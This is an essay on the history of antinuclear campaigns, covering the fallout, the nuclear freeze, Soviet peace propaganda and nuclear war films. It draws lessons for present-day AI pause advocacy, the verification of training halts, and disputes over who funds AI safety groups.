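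The fallout campaign may have won a treaty because people act on what they can see in their own families and ignore models, but other differences between the two campaigns might also explain it. Fallout was already happening, whereas nuclear winter would happen only after a war. Governments could also stop most fallout with little sacrifice by moving their tests underground, but they could not prevent nuclear winter without giving up most of their weapons.

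Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) make a similar claim about AI in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*. They accept that AI could cause human extinction but argue that talking about it doesn't mobilize the public, because people avoid thinking about death, underestimate exponential growth and can't relate the danger to their own lives. They admit that applying these psychological findings to AI is an inference. Their direct evidence is a survey of 1,063 Americans in October 2025, which compared 18 short messages, three on each of six themes. In each of 15 rounds, respondents saw four messages and chose the ones most and least likely to make them act, for example by signing a petition. Messages about jobs did best, followed by those about children, and those about extinction did worst.

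The ranking fits the history of fallout, but it is weaker evidence than it looks. Respondents had to choose a winner from each set of four messages, so the survey would have produced a ranking even if none of the messages would persuade anyone to sign anything. Each theme had only three messages, so one bad slogan could also drag the whole theme to a low rank, as nearly happened to mental health. According to the abstract, extinction came last in every demographic group, but the paper also reports that it came fourth of six among people aged 18 to 24. In separate interviews by the group that ran the survey, people who cared about jobs seldom saw them as a political issue and thought retraining was their own responsibility. The survey also took place nine months before the break-in at Hugging Face.

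Trippenbach and colleagues hope that rules won by worried parents will extend to larger dangers. A law passed after a teenager's suicide might require companies to test and audit their systems before release, and governments could then use the same audits to look for catastrophic risks. They acknowledge that campaigns might instead win shallow measures that calm the public. The test ban illustrates this risk, since it reduced the fallout in milk but let both governments keep designing bombs. A company could likewise make its chatbot safe for teenagers and keep building the systems that Geoffrey Hinton fears.

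Arms control treaties followed the test ban in 1968 and 1972. By then most of the parents had stopped campaigning, and diplomats and arms-control specialists negotiated the agreements.

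## The nuclear freeze campaign

In June 1979 the American and Soviet leaders signed SALT II, a second treaty on long-range missiles and bombers, but the US Senate never ratified it, and both countries kept building new weapons. Over the next four years the nuclear freeze campaign, which wanted both countries to stop adding to their nuclear arsenals, won the support of about three-quarters of Americans and a majority of the House of Representatives. The two governments never agreed to a freeze.

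### Randall Forsberg's proposal

Randall Forsberg began as a typist at the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute. There, according to the publisher Macmillan, she learned that test ban talks had broken down because the Americans insisted on seven inspections a year and the Soviets would accept only three. She wondered why they had not compromised on five. By 1979 she was studying military policy at MIT and speaking to peace groups.

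Several of those groups already wanted the United States to stop making nuclear weapons, even if the Soviet Union did not. The historian Lawrence Wittner recounts in *The Nuclear Freeze and Its Impact* that Forsberg told their activists that December to ask both countries to stop. If the activists did so, she said, "the great majority of the American people would completely agree with you." She had also thought of campaigning against military intervention abroad, but dropped the idea.

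In April 1980 Forsberg's institute and three peace groups published her four-page "Call to Halt the Nuclear Arms Race". She proposed that the United States and the Soviet Union stop testing, producing and deploying nuclear weapons, along with the missiles and new aircraft designed mainly to carry them. She explained in Time's *Thinking About The Unthinkable* that the goal "had to be simple, effective and bilateral in order to involve people."

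The word "mutual" protected supporters from the charge that they wanted America to disarm alone, and "verifiable" reassured people who distrusted Moscow. People could support a "halt" without knowing about missile types or having an opinion about how many warheads were enough. Pacifists could support it as the first step to abolition, and people who believed in deterrence could support it because the country already had plenty of weapons.

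The National Academies' *The Nuclear Freeze* recounts that the United States offered the Soviet Union a partial freeze in 1964, before Forsberg proposed hers, and that the Soviets refused because it would have kept them in second place. In 1982 Ronald Reagan objected that a freeze would do the same to the United States. Forsberg argued that the two arsenals were now roughly equal, so neither side would lose by stopping. Her proposal depended on this claim, though the campaign's slogan left it out.

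### From town meetings to Central Park

The campaign's leaders planned to win over peace groups first, then larger organizations and the general public, before entering elections. But enthusiasts in western Massachusetts went ahead and put a freeze on the ballot in November 1980. It passed in 59 of the 62 towns that voted on it. The historian Henry Maar reports in *A Force to be Reckoned With* that it passed in 30 of the 33 communities there that voted for Reagan the same day.

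The campaign's organizers worked hard to look respectable. They turned down offers of office space from East Coast peace groups and put their headquarters in St. Louis. Officials in the new Reagan administration unintentionally helped the campaign by talking about surviving a nuclear war. In March 1982, 159 of 180 Vermont town meetings voted for a freeze.

Others supplied the frightening part of the message. Helen Caldicott, an Australian pediatrician, helped revive Physicians for Social Responsibility, whose doctors told audiences what a bomb would do to their own city and its hospitals. Jonathan Schell's *The Fate of the Earth*, which began as three essays in The New Yorker, argued that a nuclear war might end the human species. Schell thought the real solution was to reinvent world politics, but readers who found that too much to attempt could sign a freeze petition.

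The churches brought in people who would never have joined a peace group. In November 1982, 276 Catholic bishops debated a letter that condemned the arms race and rejected talk of "winnable" nuclear wars. A later draft asked governments to "curb" new weapons, but the bishops restored the stronger "halt" before adopting the letter in May 1983. Among evangelical leaders, Billy Graham spoke in favor of the freeze, while Jerry Falwell bought newspaper advertisements against "freezeniks". Gallup found that evangelicals overall favored a freeze by more than three to one.

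On June 12, 1982, a crowd filled New York's Central Park to demand a nuclear freeze and more spending on human needs. Overpeck puts the crowd at hundreds of thousands, and Wittner at nearly a million. That fall, ten states, the District of Columbia, and 37 cities and counties voted on a freeze. It passed in nine of the states and all but three of the other places. About a third of the American electorate lived where it was on the ballot.

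California, Reagan's home state, was the closest of the big contests, with the freeze winning by 52% to 48%. Supporters there had gathered over 750,000 signatures and spent about $2 million on advertisements. One activist told the writer Paul Loeb that this spending had done little to build local groups that could produce a hundred letters at short notice.

### What people were agreeing to

An AP/NBC poll in April 1982 found 74% in favor of a verifiable freeze by both countries and 18% against. Wittner reports that five polls in 1983 averaged 72% in favor and 20% against, almost the same as six polls the year before. According to Fiske, support varied little by sex, age, income or education, but the typical American opposed a unilateral freeze.

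Overpeck notes that about as many Americans doubted that the Soviet Union would honor a freeze as supported one. These views may be compatible. People asked about a "verifiable" freeze may assume that inspectors would catch any cheating, but experts disagreed about whether they would. Respondents could therefore support the freeze in the question and still oppose any that the two governments were likely to sign.

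Support for a freeze was lower when people had more answers to choose from. The Chicago Council on Global Affairs' *1982 Chicago Council Survey*, for which Gallup interviewed 1,547 adults that autumn, asked whether the United States should stop building nuclear weapons if the Soviets agreed to stop, stop regardless, or keep building regardless. Over half chose the mutual halt, a smaller majority than in the yes-or-no polls. The survey also asked whether a freeze should come "right now if the Soviets would agree" or only after an American buildup. A strong majority wanted it right now, but both options included a freeze.

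A Newsweek poll in March 1982 found that 60% of respondents favored a freeze and 43% had not heard of the freeze campaign, so some people favored a freeze without knowing about the campaign. The poll is good evidence that people liked Forsberg's wording, but it is a poor measure of how many would act on their support.

The referendums had similar problems. *The Hard Facts the Nuclear Freeze Ignores* (1982), published by the conservative Heritage Foundation the day after the November vote, argued that people facing a yes-or-no choice had used the ballot to express a general hope for fewer nuclear weapons. The criticism was fair, particularly for New Jersey, where the measure also proposed to spend the savings on "human needs and tax reduction", and few people would vote against both. But the paper also said that Americans had consistently opposed any agreement that left their country behind,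 and Forsberg's supporters could reply that a freeze at equal strength would not do so.

### Reagan's answer to the freeze

David Gergen, Reagan's communications director, recalled that many in the administration saw the freeze as "a dagger pointed at the heart of the administration's defense program." In the spring of 1982, officials set up a group to oppose the freeze, with members from the CIA, the Pentagon and the State Department, and sent speakers around the country.

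White House memos that Maar found in the Reagan Library show a subtler plan. One aide advised against deriding people whose belief in a freeze might have moral roots. Another wrote that the administration would not succeed in "co-opting any significant part of the freeze movement" unless it adopted the word "freeze". Senators Henry Jackson and John Warner had proposed a freeze that would begin only after both sides had cut their forces to an equal, lower level. Reagan endorsed their proposal, which let him say he was for a freeze while building the missiles that Forsberg wanted to stop.

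Senators Edward Kennedy and Mark Hatfield introduced a freeze resolution in March 1982. The next month, Reagan said on the radio that a nuclear war "cannot be won and must never be fought", words he and Gorbachev would repeat in a joint statement in 1985. He told protesters, "I'm with you", and announced that talks on cutting long-range weapons would open in June. Many observers doubted that he meant it, because he wanted the deepest cuts in land-based missiles, where the Soviet Union was ahead.

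By November 1982, Reagan was alleging that foreign agents had helped to start the freeze movement. In March 1983 he told a meeting of evangelicals that he would agree to a freeze "if only we could freeze the Soviets' global desires." An unsigned memo that circulated in the White House suggested using the abortion issue to draw Catholics away from their bishops' position on the freeze.

Two weeks after speaking to the evangelicals, Reagan announced the Strategic Defense Initiative, a program to develop defenses against nuclear missiles. Maar thinks the announcement took momentum from the freeze campaign, because Reagan could now promise to protect people from the bomb. The physicist Edward Teller had written to him in July 1982 that such technology would be "a uniquely effective reply" to the campaign. The letter is evidence that Reagan heard this argument, but it doesn't show that the argument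 persuaded him. He had for years disliked relying on retaliation and might have wanted a missile defense anyway.

### A resolution that both sides claimed

In August 1982 the House voted 204 to 202 for a freeze that would follow arms reductions, rather than an immediate freeze. Democrats gained seats that November, and on May 4, 1983, the House passed a freeze resolution by 278 to 149.

By then opponents had added so many amendments that they claimed victory too. The resolution still put the freeze before reductions, but under one amendment the freeze would end if reductions did not follow within a set time. It also called for the United States to keep modernizing its deterrent forces, although Forsberg wanted modernization to stop. The resolution was not binding, and later that month Congress approved money for the MX, a new missile with ten warheads. Some members voted for both the freeze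 and the missile. On October 31 the Senate set aside the Kennedy–Hatfield version by 58 votes to 40.

Congress argued partly about which country was ahead. The Soviet Union had more and larger land-based missiles, while the United States had more warheads on submarines and bombers. Critics also objected that a freeze would stop improvements to bombers but not to the air defenses meant to shoot them down. The House responded by adding air defenses to its resolution, which meant inspectors would have more to check.

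The National Academies found no authoritative, detailed statement of what a freeze would cover. Some aircraft could carry either nuclear or conventional bombs, and Forsberg's supporters offered several ways to handle them, including leaving them out of the freeze. These proposals were reasonable starting points for a negotiation, but specialists who had spent years on SALT II expected that negotiating the details would take years more.

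### Why the campaign faded

Media coverage of the freeze campaign fell sharply after 1983. The Democrats put a freeze in their 1984 platform, and their presidential candidate, Walter Mondale, supported it, but Reagan won 49 states. In 1987 the campaign merged with SANE, an older antinuclear group.

The sociologist David Meyer has spent decades studying why the freeze campaign declined. *Institutionalizing Dissent* (Meyer, 1993) uses the campaign to study how American political institutions cope with dissident movements. More recently, in *How to Save the World*, Meyer has argued that protest declines when governments appear able to manage the problem, even if they haven't solved it. By this account, Reagan's softer language and new negotiating offers made another march seem less necessary.

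This explanation fits 1984 less well. The Soviet delegations left the missile talks in Geneva late in 1983 and did not return until March 1985, so for over a year the two governments were visibly not managing the problem. Meyer could reply that many Americans blamed Moscow, especially after the attack on the Korean airliner, and that Reagan gave a conciliatory speech in January 1984 in which he imagined a Russian couple and an American couple talking about their children. That seems plausible, but it means that Reagan's tone reassured people more than any progress on arms control did.

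Maar puts more of the blame on politicians, who gained votes from the freeze and then diluted it. The campaign's next step supports his view. In December 1983 its national conference decided to press Congress to cut off money for testing warheads and for testing and deploying new missiles, as long as the Soviet Union stopped too. Under that plan, members of Congress could no longer vote for both the freeze and the MX missile, and the campaign lost some of its supporters in Congress.

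The freeze demand may have been too simple to become policy. Common Dreams' *Framing Matters* (2012) praises that simplicity, summing up the demand as stopping, and then reducing, "together". Meyer also thinks movements need demands that fit on a placard. Forsberg's wording let people cooperate without settling whether they wanted to abolish nuclear weapons or just keep the ones they had. But a treaty or a budget would require settling such questions, and each answer would lose some supporters. The loss of votes in Congress fits this explanation as well as it fits Maar's. Neither explanation requires the public to have changed its mind, and the polls through 1983 suggest that it hadn't.

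### The freeze and an AI pause

People who want to halt or slow AI development have to answer the questions that Forsberg's supporters faced. The table compares her proposal with the AI statements of 2023, 2025 and 2026.

| Proposal | Who must halt | How others check | What ends the halt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear freeze, 1980 | The American and Soviet governments | Satellites and other intelligence, plus some inspections | No date; negotiated reductions were to follow |
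| Pause letter, 2023 | All AI laboratories, with governments stepping in if they refuse | "Verifiable", but no method given | At least six months |
| Superintelligence statement, 2025 | Anyone developing superintelligence | Not stated | Broad scientific agreement that it is safe, and strong public support |
| "Pacing the Frontier", 2026 | Nobody yet | Tools that the signers want the government to help develop | Not applicable |

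The United States and the Soviet Union owned nearly all the world's nuclear warheads, so two governments could have carried out a freeze. An AI halt would require several competing companies and at least two governments to take part. A company that stopped alone would be like a country that froze its arsenal alone, and few Americans wanted the United States to do that in 1982. Even if every American company stopped together, people worried about China would still call the halt unilateral.

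Forsberg's supporters argued that a complete halt is easier to check than a limit, because inspectors wouldn't have to count missiles if a single new one leaving a factory was a violation. The plants that made bomb material were also large and hard to hide. AI data centers are large too, but a satellite can't tell whether the chips inside are training a more powerful model or answering customers' questions. Nearly all of this hardware can do both, a problem the freeze faced with aircraft that could carry either nuclear or conventional weapons. A ban on all uses of the hardware would be easier to check than a ban on training, but it would also shut down services that people rely on.

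Undetected cheating could also matter more under an AI halt than under a nuclear freeze. Each side had 20,000 to 30,000 warheads, so Forsberg's supporters could reasonably say that a few secret ones would make no difference. If the people who warn of AI catastrophe are right, one secret training run might produce the system that the halt was supposed to prevent.

A halt with a fixed end, like the six-month pause proposed in the 2023 letter, is easier to accept, but companies can use the time to prepare their next system. The 2025 statement avoids this by setting conditions instead of a date. A government could check whether reductions had followed a nuclear freeze by counting missiles, but nobody has specified how many scientists would have to agree that superintelligence is safe, or who would survey them.

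## Soviet peace propaganda and the charge of manipulation

Reagan's allegation that foreign agents helped start the freeze movement had some basis, because the Soviet Union had run peace campaigns abroad for over thirty years and secretly paid for many of them. But people who said Moscow was "behind" the Western movements were combining four claims with different levels of support. There is overwhelming evidence that Moscow wanted the movements to succeed and strong evidence that it funded some groups, but the evidence that it influenced their positions is patchy, and the evidence that it caused their growth is weak.

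### Half a billion signatures

Soviet officials used the term "active measures" for covert and semi-covert operations to influence foreign opinion and politics. Their main instrument in the peace campaigns was the World Peace Council, whose first president was Frédéric Joliot-Curie, the French physicist who later signed Russell's manifesto. Even Marx Memorial Library's sympathetic *The Threat of Nuclear War and the Stockholm Appeal* says that the Council rejected pacifism and the non-aligned peace movement. John Barron's *The KGB's Magical War for 'Peace'* (1982), a Reader's Digest article hostile to the Council, lists events the Council did not protest, including the Soviet invasions of Hungary and Czechoslovakia. The Council had no visible income, yet it paid for offices in three cities and for international assemblies.

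The best-known Soviet peace campaign was the Stockholm Appeal of March 1950, which demanded a ban on atomic weapons under strict international control and said that any government that used them first would be a war criminal. Organizers claimed 482,482,199 signatures, according to *The World Peace Movement*, a document in the CIA's files. Many came from countries where refusing to sign could be dangerous. The Institute of National Remembrance's *Warsaw event of the communists of the world* includes frames from a propaganda film that Poland's interior ministry produced about the signing there. A ban suited Moscow, since the United States had about 300 bombs in 1950 and the Soviet Union had about five.

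Millions of French and Italians also signed the Soviet-backed Appeal, and nobody forced them to. In the United States, the Black scholar W. E. B. Du Bois led a small group that circulated it. The government prosecuted him in 1951 for failing to register as a foreign agent, but the judge acquitted him because prosecutors had not shown that he was acting for anyone abroad.

### The neutron bomb

The neutron bomb was a small nuclear warhead designed to kill mainly by radiation. NATO could use it against Soviet tanks with less damage to nearby German towns. Soviet propagandists called it the ideal capitalist weapon because it destroyed people and spared property.

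Barron dates the Soviet campaign against the neutron bomb from July 9, 1977, when the Soviet news agency attacked President Carter over the weapon. The World Peace Council held a week of protests that August, and in March 1978 some 40,000 people marched in Amsterdam in a protest organized mainly by the Dutch Communist Party. Carter put off production on April 7. A Hungarian Communist official called the campaign one of the most successful since the Second World War, and the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, decorated his ambassador to the Netherlands. InsideHook's *Inside a ‘$100 Million’ Russian Propaganda Operation, 40 Years Ago* reports that CIA director William Casey put the cost at about $100 million at a Halloween party in 1984.

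This is the best candidate for a Soviet campaign that changed Western policy, but the Soviet Union did not start the controversy. Aquino (2002) traces it to a Washington Post story of June 6, 1977, a month before the Soviet news agency's attack, and says that Senator Mark Hatfield led the opposition in Congress. Barron gives another reason for Carter's decision. Carter would build the weapon only if European governments first agreed to accept it, and their leaders wanted it privately but would not say so in public. Soviet propaganda probably made it harder for them to agree. Casey's estimate and Brezhnev's medal are evidence of Moscow's effort and satisfaction, but they don't show how many Dutch people would have marched anyway.

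### The hall in Krefeld

After 1989, researchers could read the files of East Germany's ruling party and its secret police, the Stasi. Udo Baron described some of them in 2003 for the Konrad-Adenauer-Stiftung, a foundation close to Germany's Christian Democrats. He found that two leading officials of KOFAZ, a West German disarmament committee, were on the East German party's payroll. They were nominally editors at a publishing house in Cologne, which also gave the committee free offices. Gerhard Kade, another member of the committee's leadership, was a Stasi informant with the code name "Super".

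The files also document the origins of the Krefeld Appeal, a petition of November 1980 that gathered several million signatures against the new American missiles. The German Peace Union, a small party allied with the Communists, had rented the largest room in a Krefeld events hall that spring, under a title that its board supposedly chose only in September. The booking contradicts the story that the appeal was the spontaneous work of a few prominent people. A board member, Josef Weber, later signed the lease as a private individual and then ran the campaign's office and bank account.

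The secrecy mattered because signers could not take the organizers' loyalties into account. The petition called on the West German government to reject the American missiles but made no similar demand about the Soviet SS-20s already aimed at Western Europe. Many signers probably opposed both, but the petition recorded only their opposition to the American missiles.

Baron also found that groups in the Communist camp held a majority of seats on the peace movement's coordinating committee. Yet he concluded that East Germany and its allies failed to turn the movement into a single bloc against the West, because too many activists criticized both sides. In October 1983, East Germany even let the West German rock star Udo Lindenberg perform in East Berlin in the hope of stopping NATO's missiles, according to *How Udo Wanted to Save the World in ‘Erich's Lamp Shop’* (2015), but NATO went ahead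 with them.

### Reagan, Reader's Digest and the FBI

On October 4, 1982, while campaigning for Republicans in the midterm elections, Reagan said the freeze movement was inspired by "some who want the weakening of America" and who were manipulating sincere people (*Remarks in Columbus to Members of Ohio Veterans Organizations*, 1982). *Peace Through Strength or Strength Through Peace?* (Peterson, 2011) finds that the White House that year was preoccupied with the politics of the freeze rather than its merits. When a reporter asked for evidence in November, Reagan said there was plenty and that the press had published some of it.

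He seems to have meant Barron's article in the October issue of Reader's Digest. Barron noted that Brezhnev had called for a freeze in February 1981 and that the American campaign held its first national conference less than a month later. The organizers invited two Soviet guests, Radomir Bogdanov and Yuri Kapralov, whom Barron identified as KGB officers. He concluded that the KGB had "helped organize and inaugurate" the campaign.

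Randall Forsberg answered him in *Reagan's remarks and a rebuttal*, published in The Christian Science Monitor. She had published her proposal in April 1980, ten months before Brezhnev's speech, and planning for the conference had begun that September. The two Russians had come to give a short public talk about how Moscow might respond to a freeze. They were unenthusiastic about the idea and wanted the United States to ratify SALT II instead. Her dates disprove the claim that Brezhnev's speech started the campaign, but they don't rule out that Kapralov influenced the people he met. The FBI later noted that he had impressed the conference and urged it to oppose new American weapons.

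The FBI's assessment appeared in the Congressional Record (1983) after Representative Bill Young of Florida asked the bureau to declassify it. It covers the rally in Central Park on June 12, 1982, in detail. The American branch of the World Peace Council and the US Communist Party were among more than 100 national sponsors. Leaders of both sat on the organizing committee and pressed it to direct the rally only against American weapons. The committee compromised on a text that addressed all nuclear powers but put its "primary focus" on the US government. A correspondent for Pravda, the Soviet party newspaper, was pleased to report that he had not seen one anti-Soviet placard.

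Young thought this proved that the Soviet campaign had worked. But the FBI took much of its account of the committee's quarrel from press reports and from the Communists' own brochure, in which they claimed "a key role" in the rally, as small groups often do with big crowds. The committee also had its own reason to compromise, since the rally's purpose was to change American policy.

The FBI did not believe that the Soviets controlled the peace and freeze movements or had "achieved a dominant role" in them. It thought the overwhelming majority of the nearly one million people at the rally had come out of legitimate concern about nuclear weapons. It also admitted Soviet influence was very hard to measure, because the Soviets tried to exploit opinions that activists already held. Time's *The KGB* quotes the FBI's Edward O'Malley as saying the KGB had not "significantly" manipulated the American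 movement.

Kenneth deGraffenreid, an official on Reagan's National Security Council staff, viewed the evidence differently. In a January 1983 memo, he argued that a congressional report supported the president's "careful and limited statement" that Soviet influence existed. But Reagan's claim that foreign agents were sent to "help instigate and help create" the movement was neither careful nor limited. DeGraffenreid also recommended that Reagan say no more about the subject.

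### Why the movements grew when they did

Moscow had tried to weaken West Germany's ties to its allies since the state's founding in 1949. Nehring and Ziemann (2012), in *Do all paths lead to Moscow?*, point out that this constant effort can't explain why non-Communists began to work with Communists in the 1980s, though earlier peace movements had kept their distance. They are responding to Gerhard Wettig, a specialist on Soviet foreign policy who used Soviet archives to argue that the West German movement followed a campaign directed from Moscow. They accept much of what he found but think he took evidence of Moscow's instructions as evidence that they worked.

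Those who dispute the charge of manipulation mainly point out that the West German peace movement was already growing before NATO's missile decision of December 1979. Villagers, most of them conservative, had occupied the site of a planned nuclear power station at Wyhl in the mid-1970s, and in 1978 a Protestant group began asking people to pledge to live without the protection of weapons. In October 1981, about 300,000 people demonstrated in Bonn with the support of nearly 700 groups, only a minority of which were connected with the Communists. In surveys, 2.7% of West German adults called themselves active participants in the movement, far more than the Communist Party could have organized.

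Soviet money may still have made the demonstrations somewhat larger, since buses, leaflets and paid staff help any movement. But these helped only because so many people already wanted to protest.

### SANE's loyalty test

In May 1960, days before a large SANE rally at Madison Square Garden, Senator Thomas Dodd's subcommittee questioned Henry Abrams, one of the rally's main organizers. Abrams refused to say whether he was a Communist. Norman Cousins, SANE's co-chairman, asked him the same question privately and dismissed him when he got no answer. SANE's board then declared that it welcomed only people whose support was not qualified by Communist or other totalitarian doctrine, and required local chapters to apply for new charters.

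Many New York chapters left rather than comply, and Linus Pauling withdrew his sponsorship. The purge did not satisfy Dodd, who kept calling SANE members before his subcommittee. Cousins had reason to act, since a secret Communist faction might have discredited the whole group, and his clean reputation probably helped when he carried messages between Kennedy and Khrushchev in 1963. But SANE had adopted Dodd's test for membership and lost some of its most energetic organizers.

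Women Strike for Peace refused to screen its members. In December 1962, a congressional committee asked its founder, Dagmar Wilson, whether she would let Communists hold leading positions. She said that unless everybody in the world joined the fight, "then God help us". Her answer spared the group a purge, but twenty years later a speaker in the Senate still called it an affiliate of a Soviet-controlled organization, according to the Congressional Record.

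### European Nuclear Disarmament

E. P. Thompson, who wrote *Protest and Survive*, helped found European Nuclear Disarmament (END) in 1980 with Ken Coates, Mary Kaldor and others. END criticized both blocs instead of expelling Communists. Its founding appeal called for a Europe free of nuclear weapons "from Poland to Portugal" and placed guilt "squarely upon both parties". END also sought out activists in Eastern Europe who had no connection with the official peace committees there.

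Soviet officials objected to peace activists who held East and West equally responsible. The FBI report describes a letter in which Yuri Zhukov, head of the Soviet Peace Committee, refused for that reason to attend a conference in West Berlin in May 1983. East Germany reportedly arrested twelve pacifists who had applied to travel there. The Stasi's files on the Dutch peace movement suggest similar distrust. *Stasi Operations in the Netherlands* reports that many of them came from the department that dealt with internal opposition and monitored contacts between Dutch and East German churches and peace groups.

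Activists in the East suffered most. Soviet authorities put Sergei Batovrin, a founder of an independent peace group in Moscow, in a psychiatric hospital in August 1982. In December 1983, the Stasi arrested Bärbel Bohley and Ulrike Poppe after they met Barbara Einhorn, an END member from Britain, and held the two women for about six weeks. Western visitors risked much less. The journalist Komisar (2009) recalls going to East Berlin on day visas in 1983 to meet peace activists, whose leaders already knew their West German counterparts.

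END's approach also divided the Western movement. Nehring and Ziemann call END fragile and say that most of the Campaign for Nuclear Disarmament, Britain's main antinuclear group, did not want to approach independent groups in the East. They attribute this reluctance to the traditional Marxists and Communist Party members among its members, and conclude that Communists had much more influence in the British movement than in the West German one. Their defense of the West German movement against the charge of manipulation therefore doesn't apply to every Western movement.

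### The KGB and nuclear winter

Sergei Tretyakov, a Russian intelligence officer who defected in 2000, claimed that the KGB had invented nuclear winter to stop the American missiles. In Pete Earley's book *Comrade J* (2008), he said that the KGB had ordered Soviet scientists to write false reports, which its officers then spread among Western peace and environmental groups. He seems to have been repeating what colleagues had told him rather than describing his own work.

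The history of the research contradicts him. Carl Sagan's group began by studying dust on Mars. A Swedish journal asked the chemist Paul Crutzen to write about nuclear war and the atmosphere, and he and John Birks were studying ozone when they realized that smoke might matter more. Leon Gouré, who studied the Soviet research for the Pentagon in 1985, found that Soviet scientists had relied heavily on American models and assumptions. Sagan's article also appeared only weeks before the missiles arrived, which would have been poor timing for a campaign to stop them.

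Soviet officials publicized nuclear winter, a Western theory that embarrassed President Reagan while he was building new weapons. The KGB could have welcomed the theory for that reason, so the publicity doesn't show that the KGB invented it.

### Who pays for AI warnings

The charges against AI safety groups involve three possible backers: wealthy donors, AI companies and foreign rivals. The table separates the same four claims for each backer.

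| Claim | Wealthy donors | AI companies | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wants the advocates to succeed | Yes, openly | Some companies do; others fund their opponents | Might gain if only American companies slowed down |
| Funds some groups | Yes, heavily | Yes, in some cases | No known public evidence |
| Influences positions | Probably, by choosing whom to fund | Plausible on particular bills | No known public evidence |
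| Caused public worry to grow | A small part at most | Partly, through products and their own warnings | No known public evidence |

The charge about donors has the best evidence. Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, has long been one of the largest funders of AI safety work, mostly with money from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook. Critics such as the writer Nirit Weiss-Blatt have mapped such grants and argue that a few donors made a small movement look broad. Advocates can reply that many of the grants are public, unlike the payments to KOFAZ. A grant can still shape a movement without any instructions, because it lets researchers whom donors like work on AI risk full time. But grants don't so easily explain the many Americans who dislike AI because they fear for their jobs.

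In October 2025, David Sacks, then the White House's adviser on AI, accused Anthropic of "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". He meant that the company was frightening people to get rules that would hurt smaller rivals. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied that the company had backed a California law that spares startups, because its main duties fall on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. This is a good answer about that law, but the company still has an interest in shaping other laws. In February 2026, Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, a political group that supports AI regulation. Opponents of strict regulation had raised more. Leading the Future, a political fund whose backers included the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, started in August 2025 with over $100 million.

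Some donors to AI safety work have also invested in AI companies. Moskovitz and Jaan Tallinn were both early investors in Anthropic. Tallinn also co-founded the Future of Life Institute, which organized the 2025 statement calling for a ban on superintelligence. That ban would stop Anthropic from building superintelligence too, so it would be a strange thing to demand if the aim was to protect the company.

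During its lawsuit with Elon Musk in 2025, OpenAI suspected him of backing nonprofits that had criticized it, and it subpoenaed several of them to ask about any connection with him. Encode, a group that campaigns for AI regulation, said Musk did not fund it. OpenAI's defenders said a company facing a hostile lawsuit was entitled to ask who was paying its critics. But a small group has to pay a lawyer to answer such questions even when the suspicion is wrong, and this may discourage other groups from criticizing the company.

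Critics who bring up China usually argue that it would gain from an American slowdown, not that it funds the campaign for one. A slowdown that bound only American companies might well help China, just as a campaign against American missiles alone helped the Soviet Union. Nobody appears to have found evidence like the Krefeld hall booking that connects Beijing with AI safety groups. Chinese and Western scientists do meet to discuss AI risks, but such contact doesn't by itself show manipulation. Forsberg's conference also invited two Soviet speakers, and its organizers had begun planning it months before Brezhnev mentioned a freeze.

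## Nuclear war in film and television, from On the Beach to Threads

When *On the Beach*, a Hollywood film about the end of human life, opened in Zurich in December 1959, a leading newspaper there complained that it played "squarely into Communist hands", as Langbart (2022) recounts in *International Reaction to the Motion Picture “On the Beach”*. American officials had already prepared responses to the film, and other governments and armed services worried about later films about nuclear war. They assumed that a film could change what the public thought about nuclear weapons, but hardly anyone checked whether it did. The best-documented effect on policy is that of *WarGames* (1983) on computer security, which depended on Ronald Reagan having seen the film.

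### On the Beach and Eisenhower's Cabinet

Stanley Kramer's film On the Beach, based on Nevil Shute's 1957 novel, is set in Australia after a nuclear war has killed everyone in the Northern Hemisphere and as winds carry the fallout south. People fall in love, race cars and line up for government suicide pills. By the end they are all dead, and the last shot is of a Salvation Army banner that reads "There is still time..Brother". The film shows no burns or bodies, and a German trade journal remarked that a real nuclear war would presumably be "somewhat less aesthetic".

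*Fallout On the Beach* uses government and studio archives to trace the official response to the film. Kramer asked to film aboard an American nuclear submarine, and the Navy's information office objected that helping him would "add an official blessing to the possibility of such an impending disaster". Admiral Arleigh Burke, the head of the Navy, thought it wiser to cooperate and get Kramer to soften the film's pessimism. By the time Burke had persuaded his staff, Kramer had borrowed a submarine from Australia.

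On December 11, 1959, six days before the premiere of *On the Beach*, Vice President Nixon chaired a Cabinet meeting that discussed the film. Leo Hoegh, who ran civil defense, said it produced "a feeling of utter hopelessness" and so discouraged people from preparing. The US Information Agency, which handled publicity abroad, worried that the film's emotional appeal would lead audiences to "radical solutions", such as simply banning the bomb. These fears conflict, since people who feel utterly hopeless are unlikely to campaign for a ban. Each might have been right about some viewers, but the officials were guessing how audiences would react.

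On December 4, the agency had sent its overseas posts guidance advising diplomats not to attack the film openly but to steer private conversations toward disarmament with safeguards, according to *Preparing for the release of "On the Beach"* (Langbart, 2017). On December 30, it sent abroad scientific answers supplied by the Atomic Energy Commission, according to *More on preparing for the release of "On the Beach"* (National Archives, 2025). The Commission said that killing everyone would take hundreds of thousands of megatons, and cited an estimate that civil defense could cut American deaths in a large attack from about 30% of the population to 3%.

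*Fallout On the Beach* calls these answers disinformation because Shute had imagined cobalt bombs, which would leave unusually long-lasting radiation, while the Commission discussed ordinary ones. But nobody had an arsenal of cobalt bombs. A viewer who wondered whether the weapons of 1959 could kill everyone in Melbourne deserved to hear that they probably couldn't. The 3% figure was more misleading because it depended on preparations the country had not made.

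The agency told its posts to report reactions to the film. In West Berlin, six of nine critics disliked it. Toronto's critics praised it, mostly as pure drama, and all but one of the Dutch reviews were favorable. These reports cover reviews and don't show what audiences came to believe, and *Fallout On the Beach* concedes that nobody can judge whether the guidance made any difference.

### Dr. Strangelove, Fail Safe and the Air Force's reply

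Two films released in 1964 showed how the United States could start a nuclear war without its government intending to. In Stanley Kubrick's satire *Dr. Strangelove*, an insane general sends his bombers to attack the Soviet Union and sets off a Soviet "doomsday machine". In Sidney Lumet's serious drama *Fail Safe*, an equipment fault sends the attack order. The president cannot stop the last plane from destroying Moscow, so he has New York bombed to convince the Soviet leader that the attack was a mistake.

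Lumet's *Fail Safe* ends with a notice stating the Defense Department's position that "a rigidly enforced system of safeguards and controls" made events like those depicted impossible (Murphy, 2025, *Fail Safe (1964)*). *Dr. Strangelove* opens with a similar notice.

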